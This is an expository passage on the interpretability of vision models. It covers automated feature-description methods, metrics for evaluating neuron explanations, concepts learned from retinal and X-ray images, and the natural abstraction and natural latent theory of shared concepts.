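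The claim that capability doesn't matter also goes beyond the evidence. All six correlations with accuracy on ImageNet and at outlining objects are negative, and one is −0.77. With so few models, a real, moderate relationship would usually fail to reach significance. The automated score gave a correlation of about −0.5 across 835 models, in line with most of these figures. That score has its own problems, and it concerned units, but together the two results look more like a mild trade-off than no relationship. DINOv3 suggests that the trade-off is avoidable.

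### How far to trust the ranking

Several choices could have affected the ranking, and Colin and colleagues checked some of them. An SAE depends partly on its random starting weights, so they fitted a second SAE to each model and looked for elements that appeared in both. For DINOv2, 84% of the elements had a match, but for CLIP and DINOv3 only about half did, so much of what people saw for those two models may reflect the SAE more than the model. But leaving out the unmatched elements changed no model's localizability by more than about three points, and ViT-S and ViT-B still ranked highest.

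The choice of heatmap matters more. When the researchers scored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, every score fell. ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed at the bottom. It therefore seems safe to conclude that DINOv2 and SigLIP are harder to interpret than ViT-B, but much less safe to extend that conclusion to foundation models in general.

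CLIP is both the judge of the descriptions and one of the models under test, but the ranking doesn't seem to depend on this. Six other judges, including two versions of SigLIP, all put ViT-B first and SigLIP last among the five models of that size. The main weakness is that all these judges measure whether a description fits the pictures, not whether it fits the feature. If an element responds to the texture of wet fur and all its top photographs show otters, "otter" will score well. The crops reduce this problem but can't remove it. An accurate description of an unfamiliar pattern may even score worse than a familiar word that is slightly wrong.

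All the results also come from the last layer and from ImageNet. The last layer may not be typical, because in most of the networks that Zimmermann and colleagues scored automatically, readability rose with depth and then fell near the end. It is also the layer where a classifier has to separate its categories. Colin and colleagues chose the elements that matter most for sorting ImageNet photographs into its categories, then tested people on photographs from the same collection. That may favour models that learned from labels of this kind. DINOv3 learned from a far wider range of images, and some of its features may be clear in satellite pictures or close-ups of fabric but respond little to photographs of dogs and traffic lights. An obvious next step would be to repeat the experiment with middle layers and other image collections.

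Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may perform so well partly because they develop "superhuman" features, which are effective for the task but hard for people to understand. This is possible, but little in the experiment favours it over the more mundane explanations. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet (84.0% and 83.9%), so that level of accuracy doesn't require features as hard to understand as DINOv2's. If such features were the source of the models' success, removing them should reduce accuracy more than removing features that people can understand, but the study didn't test this.

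A low score also doesn't show that people can't understand a feature, because they might learn it with practice. Participants had nine photographs, a synthetic image and some heatmaps, and the whole session took 10 to 13 minutes.

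## Concepts that people have no word for

Some features respond consistently and help the network with its task, yet nobody can find a phrase that fits them. This can happen for several reasons. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would enable a person to predict the feature's response to new images:

| Kind of concept | What people need in order to predict the response | Example |
|---|---|---|
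| Long to describe | a sentence or two | grass near animals, but not other grass |
| Visible but unnamed | a few example images | a texture that people can match by eye but can't put into words |
| Learnable | practice with feedback | signs of a patient's sex in a photograph of the retina |
| Beyond perception | no amount of practice is enough | the faint noise that makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon |

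The lack of a good phrase for a feature doesn't by itself show which row the feature belongs in, because the description may just be bad. Machines now usually write the descriptions, since large models have far too many features for people to describe one by one.

### How machines write descriptions

Network Dissection could only choose among concepts that people had already marked in its images. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, which writes free text instead. They showed people the 15 images that most strongly activated a unit, with the active regions marked, and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 units. A captioning model trained on their answers estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give the description d for the regions E. A language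 model estimates p(d), the probability of that description for any unit at all. MILAN then looks for the description with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where λ is 0.2. The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose a unit responds to text on screens, and people would describe its images as "text" 20% of the time and as "text on screens" 10% of the time. If 5% of all units get the description "text" and only 0.1% get "text on screens", the scores are −1.01 and −0.92, so MILAN chooses the more specific phrase.

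MILAN's descriptions of units in new networks were closer to people's descriptions than Network Dissection's labels were (0.31 to 0.38 on a measure of text similarity, against 0.21 to 0.25). Hernandez and colleagues also used the descriptions to improve a classifier. They trained it on photographs, half of which had the correct category printed in a corner, then tested it on photographs with random labels printed on them. MILAN identified 300 units that responded to text, and switching off 13 of them raised accuracy from 58.8% to 63.7%. But MILAN did badly with things its annotators had never described, and once described brass instruments as noodle dishes.

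An approach that needs fewer resources uses CLIP to compare a unit's top images with a long list of phrases and pick the closest, but the right phrase has to be on the list. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to add to the list. It starts with ten ImageNet category names, five that score well for the unit and five random ones. In each of ten rounds, the language model uses the scores so far to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures is the concept's score. For one unit, early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the process arrived at "weightlifting". For 25% of units on average, the winning phrase was one that the language model had added.

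Other systems let a language model design its own experiments. The best known is MAIA (2024), which can look at a feature's top images, generate new ones, edit existing ones and measure the feature's response. For example, it could make the red sports car blue and measure how the response changes. MAIA is still in use, and *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a version that labels visual concepts and has to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

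Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a step in which the agent, SAIA, checks its own conclusion about what a model relies on to recognise a given thing. A separate language model writes prompts for pictures that should get high scores and pictures that should get low ones if the conclusion is right. If the model's scores don't separate the two groups well enough, SAIA starts another round of experiments. Li and colleagues tested it on 130 models with a known quirk, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach. A language model given the true answers chose SAIA's descriptions over those of each rival, including MAIA, about 60% of the time, a fairly modest improvement. SAIA also reported that CLIP uses classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and that the object detector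 YOLOv8 uses crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

Researchers can also build the labels into the model. idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026) describes a system from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in which a small network translates the numbers for each image patch into concepts with short, readable labels. This is convenient, but some concepts have no short label.

### Descriptions that fit only the strongest responses

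The usual way to check a description is to show people a feature's top images and ask whether the description fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a simple example to explain why this isn't enough. A unit responds only to pets, and the probing set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. There are at least three ways to score a description. *Recall*, in this paper, is the share of pictures activating the unit that the description fits. *Precision* is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the unit. The third is the overlap score from Network Dissection.

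| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a model has learned the concept "pet". Checking a label against only the top images measures recall, and "animal" scores as well as "pet" because it also covers all of those images. If we measure only precision, the narrower label "dog" scores as well as "pet".

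Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into a test of 18 measures. They altered correct descriptions by either removing half of the images each one applied to or adding random images until there were twice as many. A reasonable measure should give the altered descriptions lower scores. Only five did so reliably: correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap score, F₁ and the area under the precision-recall curve.

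Even a good measure can fail on a bad sample of images. Suppose a unit responds only to dogs, and a collection of 10,000 photographs contains 200 dogs and 800 other animals. Over the whole collection, the description "animal" has an F₁ of 2 × 200 / (200 + 1,000) = 0.33. But on a sample of 25 of the dogs and 25 random photographs, which will include only about two other animals, its F₁ is 2 × 25 / (25 + 27) = 0.96. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation also stops passing their test when half the sample consists of top images. Such samples are common because they take little work. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), for instance, writes a description from up to five top examples, then computes F₁ on other positive examples and random negatives. The automated score that Chiaburu and colleagues used for SAE elements also mixes top and random images,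 but it is less vulnerable because it covers every patch, including the inactive patches of the top images.

Generated pictures tend to cause the opposite error, missing part of what a unit responds to. If someone guesses that the pet unit responds to dogs and generates pictures of dogs, the unit will respond to all of them, and the test won't show that it also responds to cats. Li and colleagues tested SAIA on ten more models that each relied on two properties. Five needed both, for example a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both properties in 80% of these. The other five needed only one of the two, and SAIA found both in 20%, probably because it stopped once it had found one that worked. MAIA never found both in either group. This is a worry for anyone who wants to use agents on polysemantic units, because an agent could describe the cat-and-car unit as a cat detector,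 generate pictures of cats to check, and stop there.

A description can cover several patterns. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) mentions methods that produce combinations such as "cat OR dog", or weighted sums such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". But we still have to find the second pattern, and a search for the strongest response may miss it. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method.

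Their results also show that a description can be poor at predicting a unit's ordinary responses. They report an AUC of 0.95, which means that a picture generated from the chosen phrase activates the unit more than a control image 95% of the time. They also measured the correlation, across a whole collection of real images, between each unit's activation and SigLIP's score for how closely the image matches the phrase. The average correlation was 0.047, the best of the four methods they compared. It is low partly because SigLIP's scores vary for many reasons unrelated to the unit. But people's scores also dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme photographs with slightly less extreme ones. Both results suggest that the top of a feature's range is much easier to describe than the rest.

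Whether a language model can name a concept also depends on the material it is given. For one SAE element in Chiaburu's study of bird photographs, the captions described one patch as lush grass (activation 5) and another as cloudy sky (activation 6). The element may respond to the plain background behind a bird, which would be easy to describe but hard to guess from captions of single patches.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

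Medical images provide harder cases, because sometimes a network's output has an ordinary name but the pattern behind it has none. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could determine a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not known was possible. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* lists the network's AUC as 0.97, after training on almost 1.8 million photographs. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in a letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had yet replicated the result. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) then got an AUC of 0.80 on a varied group of clinic patients, in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*. Networks therefore seem able to determine sex from retinal photographs,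 though how well they do it depends a lot on the photographs and the amount of training data.

Heatmaps for Poplin's network highlighted the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. As with the red sports car, the heatmaps show where to look but don't identify which feature matters there.

One way to find out how men's and women's retinas differ is to start with features that doctors already know how to measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* summarises a study by Yamashita and colleagues that combined such measurements to predict sex and reached an AUC of 0.779 in young adults. Women's retinas were greener and bluer, with a more oval optic disc and one artery closer to the centre of vision.

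Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, raise two objections to this. Yamashita's team tested about 40 measurements on the same photographs without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about two out of 40 useless measurements will look significant by chance. It is also unclear whether networks use any of these signs.

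In a 2023 paper, Delavari and colleagues started with a network instead. They used 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes to train and test it, then studied heatmaps and feature visualisations and listed the 14 differences between male and female eyes that these suggested. They measured all 14 on 100 new photographs and found that nine were significant. They retested those nine on another 400 photographs, this time correcting for multiple tests, and five were still significant. Male eyes had longer vessels, with more branches and more branching points, and the vessels covered more of one quadrant of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in male eyes.

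The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists were no better than chance at telling male from female eyes, and no better than 31 people without medical expertise. After a brief session, their scores improved by 2.63 standard deviations. That is a very large effect by the standards of psychology, but it doesn't measure how accurate they became. If their scores had a standard deviation of five percentage points, for example, the gain would be about 13 points, which would leave them far behind the best networks.

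This is the best evidence that people can learn to see something they first found out about from a vision model, but it is weaker evidence that the doctors learned the *model's* concept. Four of the five signs describe the vessels, and an eye with longer vessels will probably have more branches too, so the doctors may have learned closer to two signs than five. The statistical tests compared men's eyes with women's but didn't check whether the network uses the differences. Someone could check this by editing the photographs, for instance by removing a few small vessels or lightening the area around the disc, and seeing whether the network's prediction changes.

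The method should be more useful for diseases than for sex, which a doctor can usually look up. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* moves towards that use by training a network to recognise sex in eyes damaged by diabetes, to study how the disease differs between men and women.

### Race in X-rays

Nobody has had similar success with the signal that Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, and the networks also worked on images from other hospitals. Radiologists had generally assumed that predicting race from such images was almost impossible.

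Gichoya and colleagues tested several explanations for how networks recognize a patient's race in medical images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only about 0.65. When the researchers removed the information about bone density, the networks' AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 in one collection. In most cases the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with all of it. They also continued to do well on images that the researchers had filtered so heavily that no anatomy was visible.

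Many weak cues together could produce results like these. If a cue is normally distributed in each of two groups and their means differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, its AUC is 0.56, about as poor as that of body-mass index. A hundred independent cues like this, added together, have an AUC of 0.92. Testing them one at a time would not reveal a good explanation, because no single cue would predict well. People might be able to see every cue and still be unable to weigh a hundred of them at a glance. This is only a possible account, and the filtered images suggest that some of the information is in detail too fine or faint for people to see.

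The concept may therefore be beyond human perception, but we can't be sure, because Gichoya and colleagues looked for explanations and didn't try to train radiologists. The retinal task also looked impossible until Delavari and colleagues trained people to do it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions networks that raise a similar question, since they predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient feels.

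A model built to detect disease could pick up the same signal. A doctor who looked at its top images or heatmaps would see ordinary X-rays and have no reason to suspect a problem. The only way to detect such a concept may be to test for it with another model, much as people use instruments to detect radioactivity.

### Do people need new words?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin words for machine concepts. In outline, their argument is:

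1. People and machines divide up the world differently, and this will continue as machines become better than people at more tasks.
2. To understand or control a machine, people need a way to refer to its concepts.
3. Existing words are misleading. If researchers call a unit the "sentiment" unit, they will tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment.
4. Long descriptions are too clumsy to reuse or combine. Without the word "house", nobody could say "houseboat".
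5. So people need new words, which should be specific enough to be informative but general enough to be useful in many situations.

They add that a word helps only if the concept is just beyond what a person already understands. Their example is a study in which four top grandmasters learned new concepts taken from the chess program AlphaZero.

Hewitt and colleagues tried the idea on Gemma, a language model. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word. One such word stood for what Gemma rates as a good response, and they trained it on pairs of responses that Gemma had scored high and low. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is small, but the training had never included "not", so the new word did combine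 with ordinary language.

They also consider the view that we already have all the words we need, because a longer description can always take the place of a new word. They reply that such descriptions would be cumbersome, but accept that one may be possible for any concept. That is a big concession, given their paper's title. If a long description is available, existing vocabulary is enough for understanding, and the new word is a useful abbreviation.

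A more serious objection is that when nobody can describe a concept, a new word for it seems only to relabel the difficulty. If doctors had agreed to call male retinas "blickish", they would have been no better at recognising them. A lesson about longer vessels and a darker area around the disc did help, and people could express it in words they already had. Hewitt and colleagues partly accept this objection, since they say that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean that we understand it. Their own experiment also supports it. To explain Gemma's concept of a good response, they used the new word to get examples, then reported in ordinary English that the good ones were effusive and the worst were often refusals.

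I think this objection is right about concepts beyond perception and mostly wrong about visible ones that have no name.

The Dutch word "gezelligheid", roughly a cosy sociability, has no exact English equivalent, but English speakers can learn it from examples. Once several people share such a word, they can compare their judgements, argue about borderline cases and correct each other. Researchers could test whether this would work for a vision model's features by teaching two groups of people a made-up word for one feature, using different example images for each group. They could then check whether both groups apply the word to the same new photographs, and whether the feature responds to those photographs too.

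## Why shared data might produce shared concepts

If two groups of people learned a made-up word from different pictures and still applied it alike, something must have led them to the same category. Many researchers suspect that for models, it is the training data. Willison (2024) quoted an OpenAI employee who had trained many generative models and noticed that, with the same dataset and enough training, nearly all of them ended up behaving alike. The employee concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else".

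This was an informal remark about behaviour, and models that behave alike can still differ inside. Braun and colleagues studied a linear network that solved its task even when its hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant. We need a theory to say when the same data should lead to the same categories, and the most ambitious candidate is the natural abstraction hypothesis.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

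Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, divided the hypothesis into three claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that is relevant far away. We can predict the speed of a sled without knowing where its atoms are.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
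- *Convergence*: a wide variety of minds and networks learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth argues that something like abstractability must hold quite often, or science couldn't work the way it does. But scientists choose problems on which they can make progress, so their successes may overstate how often short summaries are possible. What belongs in a summary also depends on its purpose. Someone who tracks individual leopards needs to know the exact arrangement of their spots, which is irrelevant to recognising that an animal is a leopard.

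Human-compatibility can't be true of every human concept. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, gives the metre as an example. Other cultures have used yards, cubits and stadia, so the metre is a convention, while distance is a plausible natural abstraction. "Sporty" may also be closer to a convention, and "red" closer to a natural abstraction. Human-compatibility also doesn't imply that people already use every natural abstraction. For example, doctors had no concept of the vessel patterns that distinguish male from female retinas, but learned some of them quickly.

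The usual evidence for convergence is that different networks learn similar features. *An ontology of representations limits of universality* objects that these networks are converging on the statistics of a human-scale world, filtered through human instruments and theories. This is certainly true of photographs, because people build cameras to suit human eyes, point them at things they care about and usually put those things in the middle. Convergence on photographs is therefore weak evidence that any mind would find the same categories. But this is much less of a problem for interpretability, because the interpreters are human too. If the filter gives networks human categories, the networks will be easier for people to understand, whether or not other kinds of mind would share those categories.

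### The pixel game

*Abstractions are not Natural* discusses what could count as evidence against convergence. A system with a black-and-white camera will not learn "blue", and someone who has never encountered a laptop has no concept of one. Defenders of the hypothesis would blame the camera in the first case and the environment in the second. The post argues that they could also blame differences in memory or goals, and illustrates this with a game.

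The game is played on a 6 by 6 grid of black and white pixels. A player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. The score is the number of black pixels in the top half plus the number of white pixels in the bottom half. A player with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels, but a player limited to a short program will need the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If a third player, also limited to a short program, scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central square, it will learn "rim" and "centre" instead, even though it sees the same grid in the same way.

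The post concludes that if convergence requires similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems learn identical abstractions.

A defender replied that only the environment has to be roughly the same. Different sensors make convergence harder, but capable enough minds overcome this, as people did when they developed concepts for infrared and radio waves. If minds with different goals and constraints failed to converge, that would count against the hypothesis, as long as their goals required general abilities and the minds had acquired those abilities. A narrow system may use only some of the natural abstractions. It could also do without them, but it would need enormously more computation or data. The defender claims that reasoning that is both efficient and correct uses these abstractions.

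Another commenter imagined both players on the same board. The player that needs "top half" would then also have to learn "rim" to predict its opponent's moves. This answers the example well, though it does so by making the other player's goal part of the environment.

The appeal to general ability makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a missing concept can be explained by saying that the system is too narrow, as an ImageNet classifier is by this standard. But the defender also says that natural abstractions form a discrete set, so weaker systems use fewer of them rather than intermediate versions. This claim is easier to check. If it is right, networks might have a feature for wheels or lack one, but they shouldn't differ by small steps in how much of the tyre, mudguard and road the feature includes.

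### What two patches of a bicycle share

*Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of this research, distinguishes the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from a mathematical account of what those abstractions are. The account starts from redundancy: many parts of the world carry the same information. Its clearest version is a theorem in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025).

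The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂. They agree on how likely every combination of observations is, but each explains the observations with their own hidden variable, called a *latent*. Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses, but she wants a guarantee that hers is a function of his, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers.

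A latent Λ *mediates* between the observations if they are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

In other words, Λ explains everything that the observations tell us about each other. A latent is *redundant* if each observation is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a picture of a bicycle. If X₁ and X₂ are two small patches of the bicycle, we can tell its colour from either. If the patches have nothing else in common, the colour also mediates between them, meaning that once we know it, seeing one patch doesn't help us predict the other. In a real photograph the patches would probably also share lighting, so a dark front patch would make a dark back patch more likely even if we knew the bicycle was red. The latent would then have to include both colour and lighting.

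A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, knowing the details of one chunk gives us almost no information about the details of a distant chunk.

The central step in the theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant:

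1. Suppose Bob's latent mediates between the two patches, and the bicycle's colour is redundant.
2. Fix the value of Bob's latent. The patches are now independent, so the colour we read from the front patch must be independent of the colour we read from the back patch.
3. But these two colours are always the same. If both red and blue were still possible, independence would sometimes give a red front and a blue back.
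4. So only one colour is possible for each value of Bob's latent, which means that his latent determines the colour.

If Alice's latent is natural, her guarantee therefore holds whichever mediator Bob uses. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, so the two carry the same information.

Alice's latent has to be redundant for the guarantee to hold. Bob could use the front patch as his latent. This is a legitimate mediator, since someone who knows the front patch learns nothing more about it from the back one. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of the front patch. Bob could also use the back patch, so her latent has to be a function of that too. A latent that is a function of each patch is redundant by definition. The theorem assumes that Alice's latent mediates, because otherwise she could choose a constant, which translates perfectly but carries no information.

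Here is how three possible latents compare if every bicycle is red or blue and each patch may have a scratch of its own:

| Alice's latent | Explains the link between the patches | Can be read from the front patch | Can be read from the back patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes | yes | yes |
| Colour, and whether the front is scratched | yes | yes | no |
| "It is a bicycle" | no | yes | yes |

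With the second latent, Alice's predictions about pairs of patches are perfect, but she has no guarantee that Bob can work out her latent from his. If his latent is colour alone, he can't tell from it whether the front is scratched.

The guarantee is also limited, even for colour, because it ensures that Bob's latent contains the information but does not constrain its form. Redness could be encoded as the jumbled values 7, 1, 9, 2 and 4, which are perfectly informative but, as Marconato and colleagues point out, hard for a person to follow.

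### Dirt on the bicycle

Suppose the bicycles are dirty, so that each patch looks red half the time and the two patches agree in only 90% of pictures. Alice takes the front patch to be the bicycle's real colour, and Bob takes the back patch. Both latents mediate, and Alice and Bob agree exactly on how likely every pair of patches is, but they disagree about the colour of one bicycle in ten. A third observer could posit a hidden paint colour that each patch independently shows wrongly 5.3% of the time, which would fit the pictures equally well. None of the three latents is redundant, and no number of such pictures could show who is right. This is close to Quine's problem, except that here the rival meanings classify some individual bicycles differently.

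*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (June 2026) uses this same distribution to show how three measures of what two observations share come apart. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers:

| What is measured | Amount |
|---|---|
| Information that both patches determine with certainty | 0 bits |
| Information that one patch gives about the other | 0.531 bits |
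| Information in the simplest latent that explains the link | 0.873 bits |

An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. Very little noise can prevent this. In another of the post's examples, two observations are identical except that 1% of the time, a coin toss replaces the second. This noise reduces the information they give about each other only from 1 bit to 0.955, but it reduces the part that both determine with certainty from 1 bit to 0.

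Exact natural latents are therefore very rare, so any useful version of the theory has to allow for errors. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if a mediator is off by at most m bits, and each observation leaves at most r bits of uncertainty about a nearly redundant variable, the mediator leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about that variable. In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. Any latent that fully explains the link between the batches therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

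For the hidden paint colour, one dirty patch leaves about 0.30 bits of uncertainty, so the bound is 0.60 bits. This is a weak bound, since the colour carries only 1 bit in total. Now suppose X₁ is the front half of the bicycle and X₂ the back half, each with nine dirty patches whose errors are independent. A majority vote among nine patches is wrong about once in 23,000 pictures, and the bound falls below 0.002 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping. It suggests that the safest concepts are those that recur across an image, such as "striped" or "wooden".

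Grouping doesn't help as much with properties that vary continuously. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (July 2026) uses a weaker measure of redundancy error, which is how much the second observation adds to what the first reveals about the latent. If r₁ and r₂ are these errors for the two observations and m is the mediation error, then for any latent

r₁ + r₂ = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + m

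where I(A; B) is the information that A gives about B. For the dirty patches and the hidden paint colour, the errors add up to 0.873 − 0.531 + 0 = 0.342 bits. So whatever part of a concept a single view can't reveal is either information beyond what the views share or agreement that the concept leaves unexplained.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob want to estimate the exact shade of the paint, each from their own half of the bicycle. Seeing Bob's half as well would double Alice's data and halve the variance of her estimate, giving her another half a bit of information about the shade, however many patches each half contains. The post proves that for two almost identical views with normally distributed values, no latent that fully explains their agreement can bring this gap below half a bit. More evidence can thus bring two observers arbitrarily close to agreement on whether the bicycle is red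 or blue, but not on the last half bit of its shade. The post suggests that this may partly explain why minds rely on discrete symbols.

Half a bit may not matter much in practice, since it could mean that two people disagree about the third decimal place of a shade. The result is more a reason not to expect a person's concept to match a feature exactly than a reason to doubt that people and models can share useful concepts.

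### From the theorem to photographs

Bob's latent has to explain the connections between parts of an image, but a vision model trained as a classifier only has to name the image's category. If the labels don't depend on colour, the classifier can discard information about colour. The theorem then gives no reason to expect the concept "red" in its last layer, however natural the concept is.

DINOv3 is a better fit. Its training error is small when the network gives similar outputs for different crops of the same photograph, so training favors outputs that can be computed from any one crop, which is close to redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that a natural latent determines every other redundant variable. So if a set of crops has a natural latent, any output that DINOv3 computes identically from every crop must be a function of that latent. The network may still learn only part of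 the latent.

People and models don't see the same distribution of images either. DINOv3 learned from still photographs, mostly from Instagram. A child learns from a continuous view of a few homes and streets, along with touch and movement. Alice and Bob also agree on the probability of every observation, but nobody has measured such probabilities for a person. At best, we can hope that people and models agree approximately on things both have often seen.

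How we divide up the observations also matters. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* introduces the problem with two agents who receive the same spreadsheet, with one feature in each column. A photograph has no columns, so we have to choose how to divide it. If we divide a picture of a bicycle into a front half and a back half, both halves show the colour of the paint. If we divide it into its red and blue colour channels, both channels show the bicycle's outline, but we can't tell the colour from either one alone because it depends on how they compare. Colour is therefore a candidate for a natural latent under the first division but not the second. Vision transformers divide images into square patches, while people divide the world into glances, moments and objects. Concepts that are redundant under both the model's division and ours are the most likely to match.

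This leaves out many concepts that people care about. A small tumour in one corner of a scan is not redundant, because the rest of the scan may look normal. It might become redundant if the two observations were scans from different days, but a model trained on single images never sees such pairs. A latent for one object is also different from a general concept. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* asks what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. It proves a theorem motivated by that question, but leaves connecting the theorem to the question for later.

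Researchers have hardly begun to test the theory on trained networks. *Introduction*, which opens the series on normally distributed observations, says that theorems in this field should lead to predictions and experiments, but mostly haven't yet. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one of the two researchers said that anyone trying to apply the work directly to language models was probably deeply confused. The discussion also reports a fatal flaw in a proof of theirs that would have extended the theorem to latents with some randomness in them. The theorem is best seen as an explanation of how concepts could be shared, and doesn't predict which features a particular vision model will have.

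### When predictions agree only approximately

Alice and Bob's predictions agree exactly, and real agents' predictions never do. The usual measure of how far a distribution q is from a distribution p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

where y runs over the possible outcomes. It is zero if the distributions are identical. We might hope that a small KL divergence guarantees similar concepts, but Wentworth and Lorell found a counterexample, which they published as *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024).

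Two agents consider a channel that takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, the other that the output is unrelated to it, and each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Their predictions then diverge by only about 50 bits, which is tiny for a system of this size, but the natural latent is the whole million-bit message for the first agent and empty for the second.

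A commenter objected that these agents live in very different worlds, and that people and models trained on similar data probably don't differ in this way. That seems fair, but the example does show that a small KL divergence isn't the right way to formalize the idea that two agents have learned from similar data. Wentworth and Lorell still list this as a weakness in the discussion of the 2025 theorem, though they think there are ways around it.

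Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity*, found a similar problem in models much closer to those that people use. They consider models that give an image x an embedding f(x), give each category y a list of weights g(y), and compute the probability of a category as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all categories y′. Standard image classifiers have this form. The question is how much the probabilities reveal about the embedding, which researchers call its *identifiability*. Choose one category y₀ for comparison. Then

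log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)]

If an embedding has M numbers, then M suitable categories besides y₀ give M linear equations, which are enough to solve for f(x). So if two models assign exactly the same probabilities to every image, their embeddings must satisfy f(x) = A f′(x), with the same invertible matrix A for all images. ViT-5-Base has enough categories for this, since its embedding has 768 numbers and it has 1,000 categories.

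The result shows that the training error leaves models much less freedom than it seemed to, at least in the last layer. If one model has a direction for "striped", an equivalent model has one too. The two models can still mix their units differently, and their cosine similarities may differ.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that this breaks down when the probabilities are only nearly the same. Suppose two models see a photograph of a zebra:

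| Category | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Horse | 0.19% | 0.01% |
| Fire engine | 0.01% | 0.19% |

The two models' predictions are practically the same, with a KL divergence of about 0.005. But the equations for the embedding contain logarithms of probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "horse" to that of "fire engine" is 2.9 for the first model and −2.9 for the second, so the first places the zebra near horses and the second near fire engines.

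The proof uses the same idea. Nielsen and colleagues take a model whose images form one cluster per category and rearrange the clusters, along with the matching category weights. Then they make the weights longer, which makes both models more confident without moving any embedding. The mean canonical correlation measures how well a linear map can turn one embedding into the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly):

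| Length of the category weights | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

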